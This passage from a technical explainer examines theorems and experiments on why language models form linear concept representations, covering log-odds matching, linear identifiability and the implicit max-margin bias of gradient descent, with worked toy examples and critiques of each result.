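The theorem includes the projection because contexts like "The boy grew up to be a" rule out "queen" and "woman" entirely, which makes the true log-odds infinite, and no finite vectors can match them. Jiang and colleagues exclude the corresponding directions from the theorem and address them in a separate argument about gradient descent.

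To see how much the projection removes, let the ruler context have the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0) and the portrait context (0, 1, 0, 0). The first two coordinates of a difference vector are then the pair's log-odds in those two contexts. If the male word is 1.5 times as likely for both pairs in both contexts, the differences could be

king − queen = (0.41, 0.41, 5, 0)

man − woman = (0.41, 0.41, 0, 5)

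Their projections are both (0.41, 0.41), as the theorem requires, but the full difference vectors have a parallelism of only 0.01. They still predict gender well when the context makes it clear. If the boy context has the embedding (0, 0, 1, 1), the log-odds are 5 for both pairs, which makes the male word 148 times as likely as the female one. So a model can predict gender well and satisfy the theorem while its full difference vectors are almost perpendicular.

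The condition fails when two pairs have different gender ratios in the same context. For example, writers might mention that a ruler is a woman mainly when it is unusual, which would make "man" and "woman" equally likely after "The ruler of a kingdom is a" while "king" is still 1.5 times as likely as "queen". If nothing changes in the portrait context, the man–woman difference now begins with (0, 0.41), and the parallelism of the projections drops from 1 to 0.71. This failure requires two contexts, because projections onto a single embedding all lie along one line.

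Jiang and colleagues concede that matching log-odds in every context is a strict requirement for real language. In their simulations, linear representations also appeared when they drew the dependencies between concepts at random, so the theorem cannot fully explain why such representations form.

### Why independent concepts satisfy the condition

If royalty and gender are independent, the probability of "king" is *p*(royal)*p*(male) and that of "queen" is *p*(royal)*p*(female). Their ratio is *p*(male)/*p*(female), because the royalty factor cancels. The ratio for "man" and "woman" is the same for the same reason, and any number of other independent concepts would also cancel. Korchinski and colleagues obtained their matching ratios for word vectors in much the same way.

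This reasoning has a gap because the theorem's condition applies to every gender-open context, including those that rule out both words of a pair. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the model of text gives "man" and "woman" each a probability of zero, so their ratio is undefined rather than 1.5. A trained softmax gives both words a tiny probability, but the data do not determine their ratio.

The data guarantee only that two pairs' differences agree on the span of the contexts that allow both pairs. With seven concepts, there are 729 kinds of gender-open context. Each pair is possible in 64 of them, and two pairs that differ only in royalty share 32. If the embeddings of those 32 contexts span the same space as all 729, which is plausible when there are few dimensions, the theorem's conclusion still holds for those two pairs, but independence alone does not ensure it.

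### When concepts depend on one another

Now suppose 75 per cent of royal words are male but only half of common words are. The probabilities become 0.15 for "king", 0.05 for "queen" and 0.40 each for "man" and "woman". The log-odds are 1.10 for the royal pair and 0 for the common pair, so the condition fails.

The damage is limited because a pair's odds still do not depend on the context. In every context that allows both pairs, the king–queen difference has an inner product of 1.10 with the context's embedding, and the man–woman difference has an inner product of 0. Projected onto the span of those embeddings, the second difference is zero times the first. If 60 per cent of common words were female, it would be −0.37 times the first, and the two would point in opposite directions. Dependence can shrink, stretch or reverse a concept's differences within this span, but it does not turn them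 in new directions.

Jiang and colleagues treat dependence differently, using a graph of the concepts (a Markov random field) in which each concept is independent of all the others given the values of its neighbours. For contexts that leave gender open but fix all *n* of its neighbours, they assume that the model's log-odds equal those of gender given the neighbours' values. They prove that the projected differences then lie in a subspace of at most 2^*n* dimensions. With no neighbours, this is a single direction, and with two, the limit is four dimensions. With twelve, the limit is 4,096, which may not restrict a model whose activations have a few thousand dimensions.

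Taken literally, the assumption is stronger than this bound suggests. It makes the log-odds in a given context the same for every word pair, so the earlier proof applies unchanged and all the projected differences are equal. But the odds of "man" against "woman" would then have to match those of "king" against "queen" even in a context that rules out both "man" and "woman", and nothing in the data would teach a model to do that.

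### Perpendicular directions for different concepts

The same framework explains why different concepts might have perpendicular directions. Jiang and colleagues call two concepts unrelated if they are separated in the dependency graph. They assume that every combination of concepts has a positive probability and that the model has learned the right probabilities wherever a word is possible.

Take royalty and gender as the unrelated concepts. The ruler context differs from the portrait context only in revealing royalty, and the log-odds of "king" over "queen" are 0.41 in both. Subtracting one from the other gives

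[λ(ruler) − λ(portrait)]·[γ(king) − γ(queen)] = 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.

Revealing royalty therefore moves the embedding at right angles to the gender difference between the unembeddings. A corollary shows that two differences between unembeddings, such as "king" minus "man" and "king" minus "queen", are also at right angles to each other. This further assumes that each concept has a single direction, the same for embeddings and unembeddings, which Jiang and colleagues call a matched representation.

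The theorem holds even when the two concepts are dependent. In the example where 75 per cent of royal words are male, royalty and gender are dependent, but "king" is three times as likely as "queen" in both the ruler and portrait contexts, so the subtraction still gives zero. This agrees with the simulations, in which directions were nearly perpendicular whatever the dependency graph. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training makes the difference vectors long while the inner products between different concepts stay small, so the cosine similarities are close to zero.

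Matching, by contrast, is essential to the corollary. Suppose that two unembedding differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. As in Yao and colleagues' rescaling example, we can halve the first coordinate of every unembedding and double it in every embedding without changing any probability. The differences become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine similarity of −0.6. The probabilities alone therefore do not determine whether two unembedding differences are perpendicular. The first theorem still holds after this change because it concerns an inner product between an embedding and an unembedding. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings and unembeddings may not match perfectly in real language models.

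Perpendicular directions are also weak evidence for the theory in a large model. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality Park and colleagues reported for other sets of concepts is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so we should expect concepts to be nearly perpendicular even if the theory is wrong. The objection is weaker for the simulations, where the models generally had only as many dimensions as concepts.

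### A token for every combination

The model's least realistic assumption is that every combination of concepts has its own token. Twenty binary concepts would require more than a million tokens, several times the vocabulary of a typical language model, and would produce about 3.5 billion kinds of context. In real language, many combinations have no word, and some words leave a concept unspecified, as "monarch" does with gender.

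Jiang and colleagues describe the assumption as a simplification that lets them find pairs of tokens differing in exactly one concept. They acknowledge that no real dataset contains every combination of concepts or every kind of context. When they left out many combinations and contexts in simulations, the unembedding differences stayed largely parallel, but the embedding differences became less parallel. The word-vector analogies of Korchinski and colleagues were similarly robust to missing words.

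Concepts that no word expresses are probably a bigger problem than missing words. The odds within a pair are the same in every context only because each token reveals all the concepts. Suppose that half of all kingdoms let only sons inherit, and that no word for a ruler indicates which kind of kingdom it is. "King" might be nine times as likely as "queen" in those kingdoms and equally likely elsewhere. The log-odds are then 2.20 when the context reveals that only sons inherit, 0 when it reveals the opposite and 0.85 when it gives no information either way. If "man" and "woman" keep the same odds throughout, the two pairs' differences are no longer parallel. Real contexts routinely change the probability of a hidden concept without revealing it.

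Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop this assumption and also allow concepts with more than two values. In their model a token can arise from many combinations of concepts, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c* | *x*), with the sum running over all combinations *c*.

Their theorem concerns the embeddings of contexts. It lists the logarithm of the probability of each combination given the context, and shows that under certain conditions

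λ(*x*) ≈ *A* [log *p*(*c* | *x*)] + *b*,

where the matrix *A* and the vector *b* are the same for every context. If two contexts each leave little doubt about the concepts and differ only in gender, moving from one to the other changes mainly the log-probabilities of gender. *A* converts that change into a shift along one direction. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) has a related theorem that uses a separate list of log-probabilities for each concept.

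The proof requires two demanding conditions. First, the context and the token together must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. If ε is the remaining doubt, the approximation becomes accurate only as ε approaches zero. Second, there must be a set of tokens whose unembedding differences span the whole space, but which imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. The total variation distance between these distributions must be small compared with 1/|log ε|, which is 0.11 at ε = 0.0001. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. "King" and "queen" imply opposite genders, so their distance is close to 1 and they could not both belong to the set. Liu and colleagues consider the second condition mild, arguing that a typical token reflects only a few of the concepts.

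In their simulations, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. The theorem predicts this, because more observed variables leave less doubt about the concepts. They also trained a linear classifier for each of 27 concepts in several families of language models, including LLaMA-2 and Pythia. Each classifier's weights lined up with its own concept's difference vector and much less with those of other concepts. This is a weaker test, because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs used to compute the difference vectors.

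### Two values and one layer

Binary concepts suit word pairs such as "king" and "queen" better than they suit many other properties. If a language can be English, French or German, there are three pairwise differences, and they need not share a direction. Lee and colleagues point out that counterfactual pairs do not extend naturally to features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues accept that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension, and give this as one reason the alignment they measured in LLaMA-2 was weaker than in their simulations.

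The theory leaves out hidden layers and models only the two sets of vectors that are multiplied together in the softmax. Jiang and colleagues consider this an advantage because it implies that linear representations result from learning conditional probabilities and do not depend on a particular architecture. But it also limits the proofs to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues note. An activation from an earlier layer goes through further non-linear steps before the softmax, so the log-odds are generally not a linear function of it, and the proof, which starts from that linearity, does not apply.

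## Two models fitted to the same text

Jiang and colleagues had to assume a particular way in which hidden concepts generate text. Other researchers do without this assumption and study how much a model's internal vectors can vary when its next-token probabilities are fixed. Suppose two networks have different architectures and different random starting parameters, but after training they give exactly the same probabilities after every context. Under a fairly weak condition, a single matrix converts every embedding in the first model into the corresponding embedding in the second. This result is called linear identifiability because the probabilities determine (or "identify") the embeddings up to a linear map.

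### Deriving the matrix

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove the result from the fact that log-odds are differences of logits. Let λ and γ be the embeddings and unembeddings of the first model, and λ′ and γ′ those of the second. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for every context *x* and every two tokens *a* and *b*,

[γ′(*a*) − γ′(*b*)]·λ′(*x*) = [γ(*a*) − γ(*b*)]·λ(*x*).

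Take the toy model with four words and two dimensions, and a second model with different vectors:

| Next word | Unembedding in the first model | Unembedding in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| queen | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| man | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| woman | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The context "The ruler of the kingdom is the" has the embedding (0.5, 1.5) in the first model and (2, 1.5) in the second. Both models give the logits 2, 1, −1 and −2, and therefore the same probabilities.

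Now suppose we know only that the models agree in every context. Comparing "king" with "queen" gives 2λ′₁ − 2λ′₂ = 2λ₁, and comparing "king" with "man" gives 2λ′₂ = 2λ₂. The solution is λ′₁ = λ₁ + λ₂ and λ′₂ = λ₂, so λ′(*x*) = *A*λ(*x*), where *A* is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Since *A* depends only on the unembeddings, it is the same for every context.

With *d* dimensions we need *d* pairs of tokens. If their differences are the columns of *L* in the first model and *L*′ in the second, then *L*′ᵀλ′(*x*) = *L*ᵀλ(*x*), and so

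λ′(*x*) = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀλ(*x*).

The inverse exists only if the *d* differences are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This condition requires at least *d* + 1 tokens. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, and Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights give exact dependence a probability of zero. The differences could still be nearly dependent, which would turn small errors in the log-odds into large errors in the matrix.

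A linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel. In the second model, "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" are both (2, −2). Linearly decodable features also remain decodable, because a probe's weights can be adjusted to compensate for the matrix. The angles between vectors can change, as the earlier rescaling example showed.

Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate best. An average correlation of 1 means that each set is a linear function of the other. In a simulation with 18 classes and two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks was nearly 1 after about 4,000 training steps. In networks trained to match the top and bottom patches of small photographs, the correlation increased with the amount of data and with network width, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden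 units.

They also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers agreed more closely than any of the three earlier layers they examined, as expected if the softmax is responsible. But these models have different numbers of dimensions and different probabilities, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) also cites evidence that a network's width and depth bias this type of similarity score.

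### All or none

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different sizes and to models that fail the diversity condition. Two such models produce the same probabilities if and only if a linear map relates the parts of their vectors that affect the logits. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

They then ask which linear properties all such models must share. For parallelism, the answer follows from a short lemma. Within the part that affects the logits, "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman" if and only if the log-odds of one pair are a fixed non-zero multiple of the log-odds of the other in every context. This condition depends only on the probabilities, so models with the same probabilities either all meet it or all fail it. If they fail it, no choice of architecture or training method can make the directions parallel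 without changing the predictions.

A similar result covers questions about a text. Let *s* be a text and *q* a question, such as "Is the text written in English?" Suppose that appending the question changes the embedding by a fixed linear rule, λ(*sq*) = *Q*λ(*s*) + *r*. A linear probe on the embedding of the text alone can then recover the probability of "yes" that the model would give after reading the question. If a second model has λ′ = *A*λ with *A* invertible, substitution gives

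λ′(*sq*) = *AQA*⁻¹λ′(*s*) + *Ar*,

which is again a fixed linear rule. Marconato and colleagues prove a general version that needs the rule to hold only for the directions relevant to the answer, provided that those directions affect the logits.

None of this implies that a given human concept is linear. The theorems also apply to meaningless strings. Marconato and colleagues note that the difference between the tokens "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the difference between another nonsensical pair. If a model's embeddings place the months on a circle, a linear map turns the circle into an ellipse, and the direction from one month to the next still changes. Marconato and colleagues therefore present their result as explaining why linear properties are so widespread, and leave open why those properties arise. On this account, a concept has a direction because of regularities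 in the probabilities, so the cause must lie in the text.

### Embeddings and the probabilities of concepts

Linear identifiability relates one model to another. To relate a model to the causes of its data, we must also assume something about how the data arise. Liu and colleagues assume that the data arise from the discrete hidden concepts described earlier.

Their proof that embeddings are approximately linear in the concepts' log-probabilities begins with Bayes' rule. For every combination of concepts *c*,

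log P(*y* | *x*) = log *p*(*c* | *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *c*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*).

Liu and colleagues average both sides over *c*, with the weights *p*(*c* | *y*), and subtract the same equation for a reference token *y*₀:

[γ(*y*) − γ(*y*₀)]·λ(*x*) = Σ [*p*(*c* | *y*) − *p*(*c* | *y*₀)] log *p*(*c* | *x*) + constant − remainder.

The remainder comes from the last term of Bayes' rule. Without the remainder, we could solve *d* such equations for λ(*x*) as before, and the theorem would follow.

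The remainder can be too large to ignore. Suppose that gender is the only concept, that both values are equally common, and that one token implies "male" with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. When the context raises the probability of "male" from 0.5 to 0.99, the sum in the formula rises by 0.4 × log 99, or 1.84, but the actual log-odds of the first token against the second rise by only 0.58.

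The theorem avoids this by requiring tokens that imply nearly the same thing about the concepts. If the first token implies "male" with probability 0.51, the sum rises by 0.046 and the log-odds by 0.019. The remainder is now tiny, but still larger than the change in log-odds that the formula is meant to describe. Solving for λ(*x*) means dividing by equally tiny differences, which can make the error large again. The proof therefore supports the approximation less than the theorem's statement suggests, and the case for it depends more on experiments.

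One such experiment used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. If the theorem is right and a feature tracks a single concept, the exponential of the feature's value should correlate with the concept's probability. Liu and colleagues used linear classifiers to estimate these probabilities for 27 concepts in the language model Pythia-2.8b. They searched 32,768 features for the best match to each concept. The correlation averaged 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the type of autoencoder. The highest value, 0.995, was for pronouns and their possessives, a concept with only four word pairs. With so few examples and so many features, a high correlation could easily arise by chance.

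### Recovering hidden factors from class labels

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves a cleaner result for classifiers. It assumes that every image comes from a hidden point *z* on the unit sphere in *d* dimensions, which represents factors such as size and position. Each class *c* has a central point *v*_c on the sphere, and its members are scattered around that point with a density proportional to exp(κ *v*_c·*z*), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. An unknown function turns each *z* into a different image. If a network with *d*-dimensional embeddings minimises the cross-entropy loss for predicting the class, its embedding is a linear function of *z*.

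The derivation is the same as the earlier one, except that the true process replaces the second network. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of class *a* over class *b* as κ(*v*_a − *v*_b)·*z*. The network's log-odds are the inner product of its embedding with the difference of the two classes' weight vectors. Training makes the network's log-odds equal the true ones, and *d* independent differences are enough to solve for the embedding. The embedding is linear in the hidden factors because the model of the data makes the true log-odds linear in them.

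Reizinger and colleagues tested this on artificial data from 1,000 samples. They measured the percentage of the variation in *z* that a linear function of the embedding could explain:

| Dimensions | Classes | Scatter around each class | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
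| 20 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | normal | 99.6% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4% |

The theorem predicts 100 per cent for the first five rows, so finite data and imperfect training can matter a lot even when the data meet every assumption. Reizinger and colleagues count both the normal and the Laplace distribution as violations, but normal clusters with equal spread also have log-odds that are linear in *z*, which may explain the good result in the normal row.

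They also trained networks to recognise the category of an object in five families of benchmark images, then tried to predict other factors with a linear model. In Shapes 3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, the correlation between the object's true and predicted size was 0.21 when the linear model used raw pixels and 0.99 when it used a convolutional network's representations. The theorem does not explain this success, because every shape in that dataset occurs at every size. Size therefore has no bearing on the category, and a perfect classifier could discard it.

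The results on photographs are also only loosely connected to the theorem. In two networks trained on ImageNet, linear decoders did better than chance at predicting most of the factors that people had annotated, such as texture and shape. Some factors, including brightness, could also be decoded from an untrained network. One of the two trained networks, ResNet50, has 2,048 dimensions and only 1,000 classes, too few to meet the diversity condition.

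### When the probabilities are only close

Two real language models never assign exactly the same probabilities, and closeness is a much weaker condition than equality. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that two models give to a token drawn from the first. A proof in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models for which the terms of this divergence shrink to zero as the vectors are scaled up, because both models become certain of the same token.

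Suppose that two models both use the unembeddings (5, 5), (−5, 5), (5, −5) and (−5, −5) for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". Three contexts have these embeddings:

| Context | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| C | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |

Both models give "king" a probability above 99.99 per cent in all three contexts. B lies halfway between A and C in the first model but not in the second. A linear map would keep B at the midpoint, so no linear map takes the first model's embeddings to the second's. The log-odds of "king" over "queen" in context B are 10 in one model and 30 in the other. That gap counts as a large disagreement in the derivation, but it has almost no effect on the loss, because "queen" has a probability near zero in both models. Contexts with several plausible next words constrain the embeddings more tightly.

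Bangachev and colleagues compared each word's ten nearest neighbours across language models and text-embedding models. The overlap was greater for common words, and the disagreement fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would. This suggests that limited data is one reason models differ. The comparison does not directly test linear identifiability, because a linear map can change which words are nearest. They also assume that representations are sums of attribute directions, rather than explaining why, and use this assumption to explain why models resemble one another.

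### More parallelism than the probabilities require

Two models can have exactly the same logits and still differ in part of their geometry. Suppose the toy model gains a third coordinate, which is 5 in the unembedding of "king" and 0 in the other three unembeddings and in every embedding. No logit changes, but "king" minus "queen" is now (2, 0, 5) while "man" minus "woman" is (2, 0, 0), so the cosine similarity between the two differences falls from 1 to 0.37.

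Marconato and colleagues point out that real models do not seem to use this freedom much. Researchers often plot representations along the few directions in which they vary most, and related pairs look parallel in those plots. Large distortions in the parts that do not affect the logits would dominate such a plot and hide the pattern. They suggest that the chosen number of dimensions may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, which would leave no unused parts to distort, or that the architecture or training algorithm may favour some of the equally good solutions over others.

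## Gradient descent and the directions it settles on

Gradient descent can make difference vectors parallel even when the predictions do not require it. In the earlier example, "king" minus "queen" was (0.41, 0.41, 5, 0) and "man" minus "woman" was (0.41, 0.41, 0, 5). Gradient descent could not have produced these two vectors from unembeddings that start at zero. Each step adds multiples of the context embeddings to the unembeddings, and the only context embedding with nonzero values in the last two coordinates was (0, 0, 1, 1), for "The boy grew up to be a". Those two coordinates therefore stay equal throughout training. To reach log-odds of 5 in the boy context, both differences have to become (0.41, 0.41, 2.5, 2.5), so their parallelism is 1.

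This argument doesn't cover real training, which starts from random vectors. A more general argument uses the fact that "queen" has zero probability in the boy context, so the log-odds never reach their target and the difference vectors keep growing.

### Weights that never stop growing

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where such growth leads for a linear classifier. The classifier has a weight vector *w* and labels an example *x* by the sign of *w*·*x*. If we flip the sign of every negative example, a correct classifier has *w*·*x* > 0 for every example, and the data are separable if some *w* achieves this. The exponential loss is the sum of exp(−*w*·*x*) over the examples. Doubling a separating *w* lowers this loss, so no finite *w* minimises it. The same is true of the logistic loss, the cross-entropy loss for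 two classes.

They proved that from any starting point, with a small enough step size,

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + *ρ*(*t*),

where *t* is the number of steps and *ŵ* is the shortest vector with *w*·*x* ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder *ρ*(*t*) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of *w* therefore tends to that of *ŵ*, which is the max-margin direction, the one that leaves the largest gap between the two classes.

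This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by exp(−*w*·*x*). If *w*·*x* is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first example's factor is about 22,000 times as large. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and *w* becomes a positive combination of them, which is the condition that identifies *ŵ*. The starting point matters less as *w* keeps growing. Under a squared loss, which has a finite minimum, the final weights can depend on their starting values.

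### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a context in which a concept is present has the embedding (2, 0), and one in which it is absent has the embedding (0, −1). The difference vector *v* between two words needs a positive inner product with the first embedding and a negative one with the second. The loss is exp(−2*v*₁) + exp(−*v*₂), and the shortest vector with 2*v*₁ ≥ 1 and *v*₂ ≥ 1 is (0.5, 1). For very small steps we can solve for the whole path from a starting point (*a*₁, *a*₂):

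*v*₁ = ½ log(4*t* + e^(2*a*₁)) and *v*₂ = log(*t* + e^(*a*₂)).

Two difference vectors that start in opposite directions then develop as follows:

| Time | Started at (1, −1) | Started at (−1, 1) | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1.00 |
| 1 | (1.22, 0.31) | (0.71, 1.31) | 0.68 |
| 10 | (1.93, 2.34) | (1.85, 2.54) | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | (4.15, 6.91) | (4.15, 6.91) | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | (7.60, 13.82) | (7.60, 13.82) | 1.00 |

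The vectors line up with each other long before they line up with (0.5, 1). The ratio of their first coordinate to their second approaches 0.5, but it is still 0.60 at time 1,000 and 0.55 at time 1,000,000.

Real models have many more dimensions, and most of them are perpendicular to any two given contexts. Suppose our vectors have a third coordinate, which starts at 3 for one and −3 for the other. Neither context has a component along this coordinate, so training never changes it. The parallelism is then 0.76 at time 1,000 and only 0.93 at time 1,000,000, although the loss falls by a factor of a thousand between those times. In the general theorem, too, the error in the direction shrinks only as 1/log *t*, while the loss shrinks as 1/*t*. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson et al., 2019) showed that the logarithmic rate is the fastest possible with a fixed step size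 for the family of losses it covers. Larger steps that compensate for the shrinking gradient improve the rate to log *t*/√*t*.

### The same problem inside next-token prediction

Jiang and colleagues noticed that next-token prediction contains this classification problem. "The boy grew up to be a" rules out "queen" and "The girl grew up to be a" rules out "king", so the king–queen difference vector has to classify the two contexts by separating their embeddings.

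Their first theorem about training assumes fixed embeddings and covers only the two contexts that reveal gender and nothing else. Under the exponential loss, each word pair contributes two separate terms, so the problem splits into one problem per pair. These problems are identical except for their starting vectors. All the difference vectors therefore converge to the same direction, by the result of Soudry and colleagues, and their parallelism tends to 1. The theorem requires only that the two embeddings differ, but the proof also requires them to point in different directions. For example, no vector has a positive inner product with (1, 0) and a negative one with (2, 0).

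This argument, unlike the log-odds theorem, does not require different pairs to have matching odds. Jiang and colleagues argue that the ruled-out tokens dominate the geometry, because the log-odds against them grow throughout training while the log-odds between allowed tokens can stay small.

The second theorem covers the case where the embeddings are trained too. A simple example has one embedding difference *u* and one unembedding difference *v*, with the loss *L* = exp(−*u*·*v*). A gradient descent step of size *η* adds *ηLv* to *u* and *ηLu* to *v*. This multiplies *u* + *v* by 1 + *ηL* and *u* − *v* by 1 − *ηL*. The sum grows while the difference shrinks, so *u* and *v* end up parallel.

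How soon this happens depends on their initial length. If *u* and *v* start perpendicular, each with length *r*, and the steps are very small, their cosine similarity is *z*/√(*z*² + *r*⁴) when their inner product reaches *z*. At *z* = 5, the cosine similarity is 0.98 for *r* = 1 but only 0.49 for *r* = 3.

For many word pairs, Jiang and colleagues assume that the difference vectors and both embeddings all start perpendicular to each other and equal in length. By symmetry, each step then adds the same vector to every difference vector. The sum of these additions grows without bound while the starting vectors stay fixed, so the parallelism tends to 1. The difference vectors also align with the difference between the two embeddings, which gives the matched representation that the earlier result on perpendicular concepts had to assume.

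Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the assumption is plausible for a large model and a modest number of pairs. But it cannot hold in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, where seven concepts give 64 word pairs per concept and a seven-dimensional space can contain at most seven mutually perpendicular vectors. The simulated vectors aligned anyway, so the assumption is probably stronger than necessary, but the theorem as proved does not cover those runs.

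### Simulations with two optimisers

For the simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependency graphs over three to seven concepts and drew each conditional probability at random between 0.3 and 0.7. They hid a random subset of the concepts in each sample and trained a softmax model to predict the complete combination. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts. Most runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Others used Adam, a popular optimiser that also rescales the step for each parameter according to the recent size of its gradient. The average parallelism was:

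| Concepts | Unembeddings, SGD | Embeddings, SGD | Unembeddings, Adam | Embeddings, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.910 | 0.923 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.959 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.966 | 0.918 |

With SGD, the cosine similarity between the embedding and unembedding differences of the same concept was also high, at 0.973 to 0.990. Using fewer dimensions lowered the alignment only slightly.

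The Adam results are surprising at first, because Soudry and colleagues found that Adam changes the limiting direction. In their tests, stochastic gradients and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, left that direction unchanged. Adam reached zero training error but still wasn't pointing in the max-margin direction after two million passes through the data. The two-dimensional example suggests how both findings can be true. Adam roughly equalises the step sizes of different coordinates. If it equalised them exactly, every difference vector would move along (1, 1) instead of towards (0.5, 1). The vectors would still become parallel to one another, because parallelism requires only that the pairs share a limit, which need not be the max-margin direction. However, a shared limit isn't guaranteed in general. Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that for AdaGrad,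 a related optimiser, the limit can depend on the starting point and step size.

The simulations do not isolate the effect of ruling tokens out, because every run included contexts that reveal some of the concepts and so rule tokens out. No run replaced these with contexts that only make some tokens unlikely. Zero probabilities also may not always help. In the runs with missing combinations of concepts, the average parallelism with 12 concepts was 0.896 for the unembedding differences but only 0.551 for the embedding differences. Jiang and colleagues suggest two causes, insufficient training and the additional zero probabilities.

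### Weak alignment in LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues also looked for the predicted match between embeddings and unembeddings in LLaMA-2-7B. They took the average difference between the embeddings of French sentences and their Spanish translations, and compared it with the unembedding differences of 27 word-pair concepts. The closest matches included the French–Spanish word pairs and other language pairs.

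This test says little about gradient descent in particular. Take the French and Spanish words for "year", "année" and "año". The inner product

[λ(French) − λ(Spanish)]·[γ(année) − γ(año)]

is the change in the log-odds of "année" over "año" when the context switches from Spanish to French. Any model that predicts the right language must make it positive, however it was trained. Only the size of the cosine similarity could support the theorem, which predicts a value close to 1.

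The measured values were much lower. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of sentences from the Winograd Schema. In one pair, a delivery truck passes a bus because "it was going so fast", and the second sentence changes "fast" to "slow". The average cosine similarity was 0.042 (an angle of about 88 degrees) between matching embedding and unembedding differences, and 0.011 between non-matching ones. They attribute the low values partly to the complexity of natural language.

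### A finite part and a growing part

Most contexts allow several next tokens, so a model has to match finite log-odds as well as push some probabilities towards zero. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed both tasks together for fixed context embeddings. After many steps, the matrix of unembeddings is approximately

*W* ≈ *W** + *R* *W*ᵐᵐ,

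where *R* grows without bound. The finite part *W** reproduces the log-odds between the tokens that do follow each context. The growing part *W*ᵐᵐ leaves those log-odds unchanged and widens the gap between tokens that follow a context and tokens that never do. It points in the direction that maximises the smallest such gap.

In the example at the start of this section, the log-odds theorem constrains the finite part of the difference vectors, (0.41, 0.41, 0, 0). The vector (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5) belongs to the growing part, which the max-margin argument constrains. As training continues, the growing part comes to dominate the direction of the difference vectors.

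The result requires that the embeddings allow both tasks to be solved exactly. Linearly independent embeddings guarantee this, but they require at least as many dimensions as distinct contexts, and language models have a few thousand dimensions and vastly more contexts. The split also depends on whether a token ever follows a context, which depends partly on how much text there is. "The boy grew up to be a" could continue with "queen's guard", and a single such sentence in the training data makes the target log-odds finite. If no token is ruled out, the loss can have a finite minimum. The difference vectors then stop growing and keep the part of their starting direction that the contexts do not affect.

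### The matrix that embeddings factorise

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, extended the analysis to the case where the embeddings are also trained. They treated each context's embedding as a free vector and assumed at least as many dimensions as words. As a stand-in for long training, they added a small penalty on the size of the vectors and let the penalty shrink to zero. The logits again split into a finite part and a growing part. The growing part depends only on whether a word ever follows a context, not on how often. As a result, contexts that allow the same set of next words end up with embeddings in the same direction.

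They checked this on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts from simple children's stories. Once training brought the loss within about 0.0001 of its minimum, the pattern of cosine similarities between embeddings resembled the pattern computed from the data alone. Large language models are never trained that close to the minimum.

A table with a row for each word and a column for each context closely approximates the growing part. Each entry starts as 1 if the word can follow the context and 0 if it cannot, and we then subtract each column's average. Using a singular value decomposition, we can write this table as a sum of patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Each word's vector has one coordinate per pattern, proportional to the square root of that pattern's strength.

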